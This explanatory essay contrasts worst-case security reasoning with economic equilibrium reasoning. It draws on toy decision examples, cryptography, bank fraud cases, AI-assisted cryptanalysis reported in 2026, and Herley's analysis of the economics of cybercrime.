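# Worst-Case Security Reasoning and Equilibrium Reasoning in Judgments of AI Risk

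## Two standards for judging whether something is safe

Worst-case security reasoning and equilibrium reasoning are two ways of judging whether a system, policy or technology is safe enough to use. Specialists in computer security and cryptography learn the first, which is to ask what an intelligent opponent could do to a system. Economists learn the second, which is to ask what happens on average once everyone has responded to incentives. The two often lead to the same verdict. When they do not, a security engineer may call a design broken while an economist expects it to work well for years, even though they agree on every fact about how it works.

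Both habits appear in arguments about artificial intelligence, especially about misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). But the habits are older than those arguments, and they are easier to explain first with an invented example that uses small numbers.

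Suppose an owner has to choose between two designs for a device. Design A loses the owner 1 dollar in 99% of conditions and 1,000 dollars in the other 1%. Design B loses 20 dollars in every condition. For now, assume the conditions arise by chance, like the weather.

### Averages and worst cases

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 for Design A and 20 for Design B, so an owner who goes by expected value picks A.

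Worst-case analysis means judging a design by how it performs under the most damaging conditions the model allows. The corresponding decision rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A's worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 and B's is a loss of 20, so an owner who follows maximin picks B.

A company with ten thousand of these devices, failing independently of one another, will lose close to 110,000 dollars with A and exactly 200,000 with B, so it has little reason to pay about 90,000 dollars more for certainty. A person with one device and 900 dollars in the bank has a better reason to choose B, because they could be ruined by a single large loss from A. An economist can account for this and still use averages by counting a ruinous loss as more than fifty times as bad as a loss of 20 dollars.

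The average is only as reliable as the 1% figure, which is part of the owner's prior, meaning the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence in question. The two designs break even when the bad condition has a probability of 19/999, or about 1.9%. If the owner believes 1% and the truth is 2%, Design A loses 20.98 on average and the owner has made the wrong choice. Much of maximin's appeal is that it needs no such figure, but it also ignores the figure when the owner knows it. Even if the bad condition came up once in a billion times, maximin would have the owner accept a loss of 20 to avoid an average loss of about 1.

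Design B is a simple case of a robust design, one that performs acceptably across many possible conditions without relying on a single set of probabilities.

### The security mindset

In security work, the "security mindset" is the habit of looking first for ways to make a system fail. Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), contrasts it with good engineers' habit of thinking about how to make things work, and illustrates it with an ant farm that he and a friend opened. The box had no ants in it, only a card to fill in with an address, to which the company would post them. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

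Schneier's other main example comes from a student on a computer security course at the University of Washington. She had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. She wondered who else could take a car that way, while most customers would have been pleased at how easy it was. Schneier was curious about the dealership's liability and whether its insurance would cover a theft, but he regarded such questions as expertise that a person can pick up later. He cared more that she had noticed the vulnerability at all. An economist would probably have started with those questions about liability and insurance.

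The computer scientist Ed Felten discussed the ant story in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten thought security people were right to be bothered that someone could have a tube of ants sent to another person, even though it would do little harm. He used the term "harmless failures" for cases where an adversary can cause an odd outcome that does no direct damage, and he warned that a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous.

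Felten's example was email. Companies that did not want replies to their automatic messages used made-up sender addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive everything sent there, including bounced messages that contained copies of the originals. Some held bank statements, and some held information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by thinking hard about what mail might go to those addresses. They could also have decided that using a domain they did not own was a bad idea, without identifying a particular danger. Felten preferred the second approach because it does not depend on being cleverer than the attacker.

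This is maximin advice, though it isn't called that. It is persuasive here partly because the fix costs almost nothing, as a company can use a domain it owns. In the two-device example, by contrast, the safe option costs 20 every time, so the owner has to ask whether it is worth it.

Several readers objected under Schneier's essay that this mindset isn't special, because good engineers think about failure all the time. One cited Henry Petroski's *To Engineer Is Human*, a book on that subject. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, gave them an answer that would seem right to me if he hadn't added one complication.

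Cahalan wrote that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a load that exceeds a limit or a flood that softens the soil, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He thought it was often better in practice to listen to the engineer, because natural accidents are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse.

There is little evidence on how security professionals think. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified as having this mindset, and found that it involved three connected activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them for flaws, and evaluating how much the flaws matter in a wider context. Because the participants were self-identified, the interviews cannot show how common the mindset is among security professionals. They do suggest that people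 who have it consider judging a flaw's importance part of the job.

### When someone chooses the conditions

An adversary is anyone or anything that searches for inputs or actions that make a system fail. Official definitions tend to be narrower. The main definition of *adversary* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers a person, group, organization or government that does harm or intends to. The broader definition also includes searches that involve no malice and no person.

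*Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, distinguishes bad luck from an adversary. Most programmers work on what the paper calls Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Designers of security protocols are programming Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the most inconvenient possible moment. One of the paper's cases is a large British bank whose cash machines had to work overnight while the mainframe was busy. The bank put each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie the PIN to the account number. Ordinary wear on the strips might never have exposed this flaw, but a thief with a card-encoding machine exploited it. He changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN and took the stranger's money, then taught others to do the same.

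If an attacker chooses the condition that the owner's device meets, the 1% probability no longer applies, because the condition isn't left to chance. The attacker picks the bad condition every time, so Design A's expected loss is 1,000. Design B still loses 20. Expected value and maximin now both favour B, so the owner doesn't need to be a pessimist to choose it.

A commenter on Felten's post gave a practical example of the same jump in probability. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string, and a programmer can safely ignore the chance that the same string also appears inside the attachment. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identity, the time and a counter, someone who knows those can predict the string and put it in the attachment. In the commenter's illustration, the odds of a match rise from one in 2^192 to one in 100.

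Much depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Internet engineers have to consider one whenever they write a standard, and Rescorla and Korver (2003) describe the usual one in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. It assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge anything sent over it, but that the computers themselves are uncompromised. Rescorla and Korver say that one purpose of a threat model is to rule some threats out, because an attacker with enough dedication and resources can break nearly any system.

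So the worst case in security is always the worst case within a chosen model, and choosing the model involves judging which attacks are worth planning for. For the device, suppose the attacker can only raise the probability of the bad condition from 1% to 1.5%. Design A then loses 15.985 on average, which is still the lower average loss.

### When the attacker counts the cost

The definition of a threat model also includes what the adversary wants, which is where economists have the most to add. In his Nobel lecture, Gary Becker (1992) said that the economic analysis of crime treats illegal acts as part of rational behaviour. On this view, a thief weighs the gains from a crime against the losses.

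If the device's attacker makes that sort of calculation, there will be no attack, because forcing the bad condition on Design A costs the attacker 5,000 and brings in 1,000, a net loss of 4,000. Conditions then arise by chance again, Design A loses 10.99 on average, and it is again the better choice by that standard. The attacker's incentives have changed, but the device is exactly as easy to break as before.

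This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant would gain by being the only one to change behaviour. The attacker would lose by attacking, and the owner, who faces no attack, would lose on average by moving to B. Equilibrium reasoning means predicting outcomes by asking what people will do once they have all adjusted to their incentives and to each other.

The conclusion depends on who the attacker is and what an attack costs. If there is more than about a 0.9% chance that the attacker bears a grudge and does not care about the 5,000, Design B is cheaper on average. If a new tool cuts the cost of an attack from 5,000 to 500, the same reasoning leads us to expect an attack every time instead of none, with a loss of 1,000 each time. Someone who relies on incentives for safety has to keep checking the cost of an attack.

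As that last case shows, equilibrium reasoning is not inherently optimistic. Chicken, a standard game with no attacker, also illustrates this. In the version Dodis and Rabin present in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, two players each choose to dare or to back down. If both back down, they get 4 each. If one dares and the other backs down, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, both get 0.

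It would be sensible for both players to back down, but that is not an equilibrium, since either player could then gain by daring. In one equilibrium, each player dares half the time. Against such an opponent, daring brings (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 on average and backing down brings (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so neither player can do better by changing strategy. Both players dare one time in four, which leads to disaster, and each averages 2.5 instead of the 4 they would get if both always backed down.

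Equilibrium reasoning also differs from averaging. The owner who computed 10.99 took the 1% as given and calculated an average. In chicken, the probability that the other player will dare isn't given in advance; the one-half is derived from the payoffs. Players may use averages to compare their options, but the equilibrium concerns whether their choices fit together.

### What the disciplines report of themselves

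Researchers have linked these habits to particular professions. In the abstract for his talk *Porting the Computer Science Toolbox to Game Theory and Economics*, Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist who works on problems from both computer science and economics, called average-case analysis the dominant paradigm in economics and worst-case analysis the approach common in computer science. The cryptographers Groce and Katz draw a similar distinction. They write that cryptography typically protects each party against arbitrary behaviour by the others, whereas game theory, the branch of mathematics that economists use to study strategic choice, guards only against rational deviations. Dodis and Rabin add that cryptographers usually treat each party as either totally honest or malicious, and that a malicious party may act irrationally.

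Some computer scientists adopted worst-case analysis for more practical reasons than fear of attackers. Roughgarden (2020) gives three in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*. With a good worst-case guarantee, users don't need to know which inputs they will meet, which suits something like a programming language's default sorting routine. Worst-case analysis is also often mathematically easier than average-case analysis. Finally, algorithms with excellent worst-case guarantees exist for a remarkable number of basic problems.

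The same chapter mostly covers where worst-case analysis goes wrong. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, finds the best solution to problems with linear constraints and routinely handles millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. Another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, has a far better worst-case guarantee but is much slower in practice, so someone choosing strictly by worst cases would pick the wrong one.

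Computer memory is a starker case. A computer keeps recently used data in a small, fast store and needs a rule for what to discard when the store is full. For every fixed rule, there is a sequence of requests in which every requested item is missing from the store. Plain worst-case analysis therefore cannot distinguish good rules from poor ones, although engineers know from experience which work better.

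Roughgarden says that if worst-case analysis has any picture of data, it is a "Murphy's Law" picture, in which the input is chosen to hurt the particular algorithm. (Anderson and Needham called this Satan's computer and used "Murphy" only for accidental failures.) Roughgarden finds that picture "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security applications. The exception for security matters because a thief with a card encoder adapts to the system under attack, while a linear program does not change with the algorithm used to solve it.

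Both professions have many dissenters. Among computer scientists, *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) still describes worst-case complexity as a predominant paradigm but adds that it can mislead. No known method can quickly tell whether two networks have the same structure for every possible pair, but almost all pairs can be tested quickly. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) starts from the hope that the world is "not quite so antagonistic" and proposes learning good algorithms from past problems that resemble future ones. This works only for someone who has a record of such problems, and an adversary has good reason to make new problems differ from those in the record.

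Economists also have doubts about priors. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes the standard approach to designing an auction for revenue, which is to maximize the seller's expected revenue given known probabilities for what the bidders would pay. The economist Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that sellers often lack such detailed knowledge, and auction designers now widely accept his objection.

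## Encryption: planning against every possible attacker

Cryptographers have taken worst-case analysis further than almost anyone else, partly because they have little choice. A cipher's designer rarely learns who will attack it, and successful codebreakers keep quiet, so nobody has a reliable record of attacks to average. Attackers can also wait. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. A message sent today may therefore have to withstand methods available twenty years from now.

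### Assuming the enemy knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy, so that an army would not be harmed if the enemy captured it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a stolen design means re-equipping and retraining everyone who uses it.

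Designers who follow the principle can also publish their work and invite strangers to break it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said this is how cryptographic systems earn trust, by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

The computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao applied the same caution to networks in 1983. The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the network completely, much as in the internet engineers' threat model, and can also take part as an ordinary user. This attacker can do anything except decrypt a message without the right key.

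One of Dolev and Yao's examples shows how such an attacker can learn a secret without breaking any encryption. Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and sends it to him with her name attached. Anyone can encrypt a message with that key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret with the named sender's public key and sending it back. An attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and passes it on. Bob follows the rules, so he encrypts the secret with the attacker's public key and sends it to the attacker, who can decrypt it.

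Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, object that real attackers do not exploit every weakness they could, because attacks take effort. This is a good objection to using the worst-case model to predict crime, but a weaker one to using it to design a protocol, since the designer does not know who will attack or what resources they will have.

### What "secure" means

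Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the modern definition of secure encryption in the early 1980s, and it is easiest to explain as a game. The defender draws a key at random, and the attacker picks two messages of equal length. The defender tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it, and gives the result to the attacker, who has to say which message it was. In stronger versions, the attacker may first ask for encryptions of other messages.

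A blind guess is right half the time. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker wins with a probability of at most

1/2 + ε(n),

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of that kind. "Efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Since the attacker chooses the messages, a scheme fails if it leaks anything that would help to tell any two of them apart.

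The definition takes the worst case over attackers, because the bound has to hold for even the cleverest of them, but it averages over keys. Suppose an attacker always tries the all-zeros key. If the defender has drawn that key, the attacker wins. With 128-bit keys, the chance of this is one in 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38), which the definition allows. Applying maximin to the keys as well would mean rejecting every cipher of this kind, since for each key there is some attacker who tries it first.

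The defender can safely rely on the average here because they set the probabilities. Unlike the owner of the two devices, a defender who draws a key at random knows the odds, and the attacker cannot influence them.

A key that is not drawn at random may offer no protection. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes hundreds of keys for RSA, a widely used public-key system, that had far too many zeros. The researchers traced many of these keys to a software bug and could break them quickly.

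The definition also leaves open whether any particular scheme meets it. Most proofs in the field show only that a scheme is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard. For RSA the problem is factoring, which means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The evidence is that many capable people have tried to find a fast method and failed, so even the field with the strictest worst-case standard relies on a judgement about how likely a breakthrough is.

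### What caution costs

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to guess keys, and on average finds the right one after searching half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. At 10^18 guesses a second, half of all 64-bit keys take about nine seconds. Half of all 128-bit keys take

2^127 / 10^18 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 seconds,

or about 5.4 trillion years, which is roughly 390 times the age of the universe.

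This protection takes the defender little extra computation. AES, the most widely used cipher for data, scrambles each block in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes about 40% more computation, but it multiplies the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10^38. Unlike with the two devices, there is hardly any trade-off, so a designer who has no idea how likely an attack is can choose the longer key. Few fields offer this much protection for so little extra work, which matters when people recommend the security mindset for AI.

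That calculation covers only guessing the key, though. The German military's Enigma machine had more than 10^20 settings, far too many for anyone to search in the 1940s. But it never encrypted a letter as itself, and British codebreakers used that flaw to find where a guessed phrase could fit in an intercepted message.

### Frauds that needed no codebreaking

Ross Anderson, who later wrote about Satan's computer with Needham, studied how cryptographic systems failed in practice. Engineers in other fields learn from accidents, but the main users of cryptography were government agencies that kept their mistakes secret. He therefore surveyed the next largest group of users, retail banks, for "Why Cryptosystems Fail" (1993) and collected cases of cash machine fraud. Many came from Britain, where banks often told customers who complained about missing money that the system could not be at fault.

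Anderson found that designers had been worrying about the wrong threats. Most of the frauds came from mistakes in how banks had built their systems and from poor management of the people who ran them, rather than from codebreaking or other sophisticated technical attacks.

A longer encryption key would not have prevented either of the following crimes. In one case, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's posted statements omitted any transaction that had already appeared on a cash-machine statement, so he could hide the thefts from her by requesting a statement at a cash machine. When she complained, the bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. In another case, two men stood in queues at cash machines and watched people type their PINs. They then picked up customers' discarded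 receipts, which showed full account numbers, and copied the numbers onto blank cards.

A survey like this can count only the frauds that somebody noticed and explained, so it cannot give exact proportions. Codebreaking is also likely to be rare among them even if the cryptography was well worth its cost, because thieves take the easiest route and the banks' encryption had made one route hard. Anderson's evidence shows that the banks had put too much of their effort into a part of the system that was already strong, while a clerk could issue a second card without anyone checking. It doesn't show that they should have used weaker ciphers. At that point, the banks would have gained more from estimating where losses were likely to come from, as an economist would, than from more worst-case analysis of the cipher.

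### A proof that left out the processor

The developers of seL4 worked to an exceptionally high standard, so bad management cannot explain what happened to it. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that it enforces confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn information that the security policy denies it. According to Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of code and the proof had 200,000, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. This kind of caution takes much more work than using a longer key.

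About four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that path before it knows whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory that slightly change how long later operations take. An attacker can work out secret data by measuring those times. Böhme reports that Spectre violated the confidentiality that Murray's team had proved for seL4.

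The proof was correct, but it concerned a mathematical model of the kernel that left out hardware timing, which the attack exploited. The seL4 team had said that the proof did not cover timing, but hardly anyone had appreciated how much an attacker could extract through timing on ordinary processors.

Extending the model is difficult. The team could add a rule against the kind of guessing that Spectre exploits, but a related flaw called Meltdown needs a different rule, and Böhme points out that future processors may introduce optimisations that leak in other ways. He recommends treating each successful attack as a counterexample, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then looking for the next flaw.

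Böhme also argues that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. This is a sensible working assumption for defenders, but by itself it doesn't let them tell a good system from a bad one. The seL4 proof still ruled out many of the ordinary programming errors that attackers exploit elsewhere, and measuring tiny differences in timing is harder for an attacker than using a common bug.

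### The 2026 attacks on 1024-bit RSA

On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA with 1024-bit keys. A key of that size is a number with more than 300 digits. Modern systems almost always use keys of 2048 bits or more, which DeepMind says remain safe (WATTBA, *DeepMind*, 2026).

Digital signatures let a computer check that a message, such as a software update, comes from its stated sender. Before signing a message, many systems add fixed data, called padding, to make forgery harder. Experts did not know how much padding helps when an attacker can get a device to sign messages the attacker chooses. DeepMind's team found that it stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the signed block.

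The team tested this in a simulation, using a trial key from an earlier academic study. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that forging one signature took 391 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), compared with 1,380 in the earlier study. It also took about four billion requests to the signing device. Antipov attributes the saving mainly to better code and organisation, not to a new way of breaking RSA. Factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

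The other finding is a way to factor many keys of the same length with less work per key, by doing one large preparatory computation and reusing it for every key. DeepMind estimates that each additional 1024-bit key takes about one-thirtieth of the computation required by earlier bulk methods. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, so it adds little per key when an attacker spreads it over a thousand keys. Nobody has implemented the method yet, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model.

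The standards agencies were prepared for both findings. NIST's recommendations have long ruled out making new signatures with 1024-bit keys, although they allow people to check old ones. Records for factoring smaller keys had also been getting closer to 1024 bits. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). People who had followed the advice to move to longer keys already had a safety margin.

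The findings are a bigger problem for how people measure that margin. People usually measure an RSA key's strength by the computation needed to factor it. A forger with access to a signing device can forge signatures without factoring the key, using less than a thousandth of that computation. An attacker who wants thousands of keys needs much less computation per key than one who wants a single key. The usual measure is correct for factoring one key on its own, but not for these other attacks.

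A large security margin can absorb reductions of this size. A thousandfold reduction in work removes about 10 bits of security, and a thirtyfold reduction removes about 5. If a shortcut removed 10 bits from a 128-bit cipher, the search in the earlier example would still take about five billion years. AES also has a margin in its number of rounds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, an attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 applies to a version with 7 of the 10 rounds, so it does not affect the cipher people use.

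Some advances are too large for such margins to absorb. The same article describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and Anthropic's model found the attack in 60 hours for $100,000. Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. If attackers could break a cipher only by guessing its key, shortening the key from 128 bits to 64 would cut the search from trillions of years to nine seconds.

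A potentially more serious problem became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The NSA had already urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the problem, told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older systems.

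The newer methods also rest on problems that nobody has proved hard. A few days earlier, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) had reported results that slightly weaken the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, though they pose no practical risk at present. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought AI had become good at codebreaking at nearly the best possible time, because engineers are still choosing and testing the replacements. He added that this would not hold if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

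Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the measure of readiness is agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another, rather than faith in any single algorithm. This is robust design because it does not depend on knowing which mathematical assumption will fail. It takes far more work than lengthening a key, since engineers have to find every place where an organisation uses the old algorithm and change it without breaking anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to quantum-resistant encryption to take several more years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They will move their critical systems first, which requires them to judge where a break would do the most damage.

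## Internet crime: why most people are never attacked

Many people reuse passwords, put off updates and pick security questions that a neighbour could answer, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. Security advice often treats a person's defences as only as strong as the weakest one, because an attacker will look for it and get in there. If that described ordinary life on the internet, most careless people would be harmed every year.

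Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this gap in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argue that the weakest-link picture fits one attacker working on one victim. Most internet criminals attack very large numbers of people and can continue only if the whole campaign makes money.

### Profit across a million users

Suppose an attack costs a criminal $1 per user targeted, succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and brings in $2,000 when it succeeds. The average take is 20 cents per user. If he targets a million users, he spends $1 million and takes $200,000 from 100 victims. A criminal who calculates this won't attack, and the 100 people who would have lost $2,000 each never learn that they were vulnerable. If the cost falls to 5 cents per user, he spends $50,000 to take the same $200,000, and the attack becomes profitable.

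More generally, let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the attack works on user *i*, *g* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of trying one user. Over *n* users, the criminal's expected profit is

g(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) − cn.

Each user's precautions change only that user's *p*, but the criminal's decision depends on the sum over all users. Florêncio and Herley therefore call this a "sum-of-effort" defence. Suppose the attack costs 5 cents a user and 90 of the 100 vulnerable people fix the weakness. The attack now earns only 2 cents a user, so the criminal gives up, and the other ten are safe although they have done nothing.

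Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. The weakness looks serious because anyone who knows the dog could open the account. But a criminal who wanted to make a living from such passwords would have to find out the names of a million users' dogs, which would cost far more than the information is worth.

This is equilibrium reasoning, and it has the same weakness as in the two-device example. The ten careless people are safe only while the other ninety are careful and the attack costs more than 2 cents.

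### Finding the few who are worth attacking

A criminal could pick out the people most likely to pay instead of attacking everyone. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* examines how hard that is.

Herley first sets aside what he calls scalable attacks, such as mass phishing emails, where doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Scalable attacks reach everybody, so he thinks everybody needs a defence against them, but they are a minority of possible attacks and are easy to notice. All other attacks take some effort for each target, so the criminal has to choose whom to attack.

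Let *d* be the fraction of the population who are profitable to attack, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the criminal to break even. He selects targets by some rule based on what he can see, such as their postcode or occupation. The rule picks out a fraction *tp* of the profitable people and, by mistake, a fraction *fp* of everyone else. When *d* is small, he makes a profit only if

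tp/fp ≥ T/d.

If one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack (d = 0.0001) and one attack in 20 must succeed (T = 0.05), the criminal's rule for choosing targets has to be T/d = 500 times as likely to select a profitable person as an unprofitable one. Herley puts the same ratio at about 14.5 for mammograms and 7.8 for appendicitis diagnosis, both of which draw on decades of data. The criminal starts out worse off than a doctor because he has to find many victims before he can learn what they have in common.

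The published version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, adds that a tenfold fall in the density of profitable targets generally cuts the attacker's return by more than tenfold. Some invented numbers show why. A criminal has 100 million people to choose from. Each attack costs $100 and a success brings in $2,000, so one attack in 20 must succeed. He has two rules available:

| | Broad rule | Strict rule |
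|---|---|---|
| Profitable people selected | 50% | 5% |
| Other people selected | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Profit if 1 in 10,000 is profitable | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Profit if 1 in 100,000 is profitable | −$4.05 million | $45,000 |

At the higher density, the criminal uses the broad rule and attacks about 55,000 people, of whom 5,000 are profitable. At the lower density, the same rule would have him attack about 50,500 people, of whom only 500 are profitable. He would lose money, so he switches to the strict rule, which misses 95% of the remaining profitable people. His profit falls a hundredfold when profitable people become ten times rarer, whereas it would fall only tenfold if he could identify them perfectly.

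Herley's own example overstates the effect of profitable targets being rare. He takes clues that give a 90% chance that a target is profitable when one person in 100 is, and calculates that the same clues give a 0.09% chance when only one in 100,000 is. His approximation is inaccurate at probabilities as high as 90%, and the full Bayes's theorem gives about 0.9%. That is still much too low for a criminal who needs one success in 20 attempts.

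A thief who has stolen bank passwords still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on by a route that cannot be reversed. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million.

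The figures are more out of date than the reasoning. Herley mentioned ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, as another possible strategy. It has since become a major criminal business, helped by cryptocurrency payments, which banks cannot reverse.

### A test on attack records

If attackers weigh their costs, they should also be slow to write new attacks while old ones still work. Allodi and colleagues modeled this and tested the model on records from the security company Symantec.

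In the model, an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw) is expensive to write and cheap to keep using. It works at first on some number of machines, and that number shrinks as owners install updates. After time *t* it is

Nθe^(−λt),

where *N* is the total number of machines, θ the fraction with the flaw and λ the rate at which owners fix it. The attacker keeps using the old exploit until the income from it has fallen far enough to justify the cost of a new one. He waits longer if the new exploit is harder to write, and less long if it would open up many machines that the old one could not reach.

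Allodi and colleagues predicted from this that mass attackers would use only one exploit for each version of a program, since a second would reach the same machines. They also predicted that attackers would prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and that more than 100 days would pass before a new exploit was worth more to them than the old one. A new exploit that gives more control over each machine should need fewer machines to pay for itself.

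In July 2013, the researchers collected data from more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share records, some covering three years. The data contained 1,573 distinct attack signatures, the patterns Symantec's software used to recognise attacks. The figure of two million attack signatures in the paper's subtitle refers to the 2,324,500 rows in the statistical analysis, each of which describes a pair of successive attacks on similar machines.

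The results mostly matched the prediction. In all four categories of software, the second attack of a pair usually targeted the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became the more likely target only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

One prediction was that attacks on a second flaw in the same version of a program would be the rarest kind, but for Internet Explorer they were more common than attacks on a different version. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws. The exploit for one was almost a copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to write. The prediction held once they removed that pair. Their explanation is plausible and even supports the theory, but an exception explained after the fact is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The results for server software were mixed.

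The statistical model also explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, though they think the busy underground market in exploits counts against this explanation. The records are therefore fairly strong evidence that mass attackers reuse old exploits for years, but weaker evidence that they do so because they have weighed the cost of new ones.

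For a defender, the pattern of attacks matters more than the attackers' motive. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then in public databases accounted for the risk of attack on the web. An organisation that tries to fix every severe flaw will spend most of its time on flaws that no mass attacker uses.

### Why precautions pile up

Someone trained in security can accept all of this and still tell every user to take every precaution. Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) explains why such advice is hard to overturn. A single successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because someone may yet break a system that nobody has broken so far.

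The claim that a long password is necessary for security is hard to refute, because a sceptic would have to produce someone who is secure with a short one. Millions of people have had short passwords for ten years and lost nothing, but anyone who believes the claim can reply that they have been lucky. The claim that a long password is *sufficient* is easy to refute, because a single break-in to an account with a long password disproves it. New attacks can therefore add to the list of precautions considered necessary, but no amount of uneventful experience can remove any.

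Herley had also pointed out in an earlier article that if a user must block every possible attack to be safe, blocking all but one is worth nothing. Someone who holds that view has no basis for saying whether software that records keystrokes is a bigger danger than a stranger looking over the user's shoulder.

Herley's argument about evidence applies to claims of strict necessity. An economist would instead ask, for example, whether people with long passwords lose less money in a year than people with short ones, which researchers can answer from records. Asking about average outcomes does sometimes shorten the list of precautions. For years many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017 NIST advised against this, partly because people who have to keep changing their passwords tend to choose weaker ones. The case against regular changes was that they did more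 harm than good on average, though nobody had proved them unnecessary.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his argument to criminals who want money, and he accepts that the older, stricter model suits high-assurance settings. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files can lose money on every attack. It also doesn't have to search a population for profitable targets, because it already has a target.

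One of Herley's own cases shows how much this leaves out. Attackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of Mat Honan, a *Wired* journalist. They took over his Twitter account and wiped several of his devices. Honan wrote that he was lucky, since they could have gone on to his bank. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because they would have struggled to turn their access into money. Herley may well be right, but Honan still lost his data to people who were not after money.

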